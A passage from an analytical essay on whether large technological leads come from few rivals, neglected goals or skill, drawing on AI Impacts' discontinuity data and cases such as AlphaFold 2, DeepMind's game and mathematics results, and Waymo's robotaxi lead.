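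All of these figures measure jumps above a trend, and such a jump can happen without anyone having a large lead. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liners. On one of AI Impacts' measures, it came 351 years ahead of the trend. According to Grace, a series of competitors had been preparing for the same flight because a newspaper had offered a large cash prize. If the winners had crashed, somebody else might well have crossed soon afterwards.

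The study offers some support for the idea that neglected goals produce larger jumps. Grace separates the main purpose of a technology from its other features, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire. The 16 measures of these features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A builder can push one feature very far by sacrificing the others. The German army's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. It was inaccurate, had a small payload and wore out its barrels quickly. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time before anybody thought it was worth building.

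Computer Go before 2016 was a similarly minor goal for the technology industry. But Grace leaves open whether jumps become rarer when more people work directly on improving a measure, the question that matters most for Christiano's argument.

Her results also complicate the explanation from selective memory. Famous inventions were often less abrupt than their reputations suggest. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is famous, but two obscure earlier gins appear to have been larger jumps, although the records are poor. If people remember inventions more for their consequences than for the size of the advance, a list of famous inventions can leave out large jumps as well as small ones.

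### Protein structure had dozens of competitors

AlphaFold 2 is the strongest case against the idea that large leads come from having few rivals, since it beat dozens of groups by a very large margin. With thirty equal teams and a *T* of six years, the expected gap is about two and a half months.

But the groups were far from equal. Suppose that each of thirty small laboratories would have taken 60 years on average to build something like AlphaFold 2. After DeepMind's success, the expected wait for the next one would be 60/30, or two years. The wait would be the same with three strong rivals that each needed six years on average. We therefore learn little from counting researchers unless we know what each group could do.

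This reply is a bit too convenient, because you can call any team weak after it has lost. It would be more convincing if somebody had pointed out the weakness beforehand. AlQuraishi's criticisms of academic laboratories and drug companies in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* come close, since he published them two years before AlphaFold 2. To show how strange the drug companies' neglect was, he asked readers to imagine a drug company winning an image-recognition contest because no technology company had invested in the problem.

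Still, DeepMind had already won once when he wrote this, and Tencent had enough money to be a strong rival in 2020. It's reasonable to say the field had few strong rivals, but that doesn't fully explain such a large margin. DeepMind also seems to have had a better team.

### DeepMind's repeated successes

DeepMind appears too often in the table for its record to be luck. The cases since 2016 cover ten domains (Go, poker, chess, StarCraft II, Dota 2, robotaxis, protein structure, images, video and olympiad mathematics), and DeepMind had the leading first result in five. If ten laboratories had been equally likely to lead in each domain, the chance that at least one of them would lead in five or more would be under 2%.

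But DeepMind chose its own problems, and it tended to choose ones with a clear score and either a perfect simulator or a large public collection of data. In Go and StarCraft, it also had no rival making a comparable effort. A laboratory that is the only one trying hard will usually come first, even without luck. A table of leads would also leave out any projects that DeepMind tried without success.

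The five successes weren't independent, either, because three of them came from one very good idea. AlphaZero used almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaProof adapted it to mathematics.

Choosing good problems is itself a skill, and it can't explain all of the large leads. Chess already had strong programs and many researchers worked on protein structure, yet DeepMind came first in both. The most likely explanation is that DeepMind was better than most of its competitors and also preferred problems where it had few strong ones.

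Google DeepMind's position in general-purpose models suggests that ability alone is not enough for a large lead. It is one of the most successful laboratories in the field, but in general-purpose models it competes with several companies that spend billions, and in October 2026 it was slightly behind the leaders.

### Waymo's rivals were rich and determined

A lack of rivals can't explain Waymo's lead, because GM, Amazon and Tesla all had the money to match it and said they aimed to. Selective memory is a slightly better explanation. Tesla is about three years behind Waymo in total driverless miles. If gaps average one year, the chance of a gap over three years is about 5% in any one domain, but about 40% in at least one of ten domains. So one lead of this length wouldn't be very surprising.

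It would be even less surprising if Baidu counted as second, since its lag in weekly rides was much shorter.

The larger problem is that the model treats catching up as a single event. That fits Go, where a team that builds a good program has caught up everywhere at once, but a robotaxi company has to catch up city by city. Contrary to the model's assumption of a constant chance of catching up, Waymo's past work keeps its value, so a fourth or fifth rich competitor might not shorten its lead by much.
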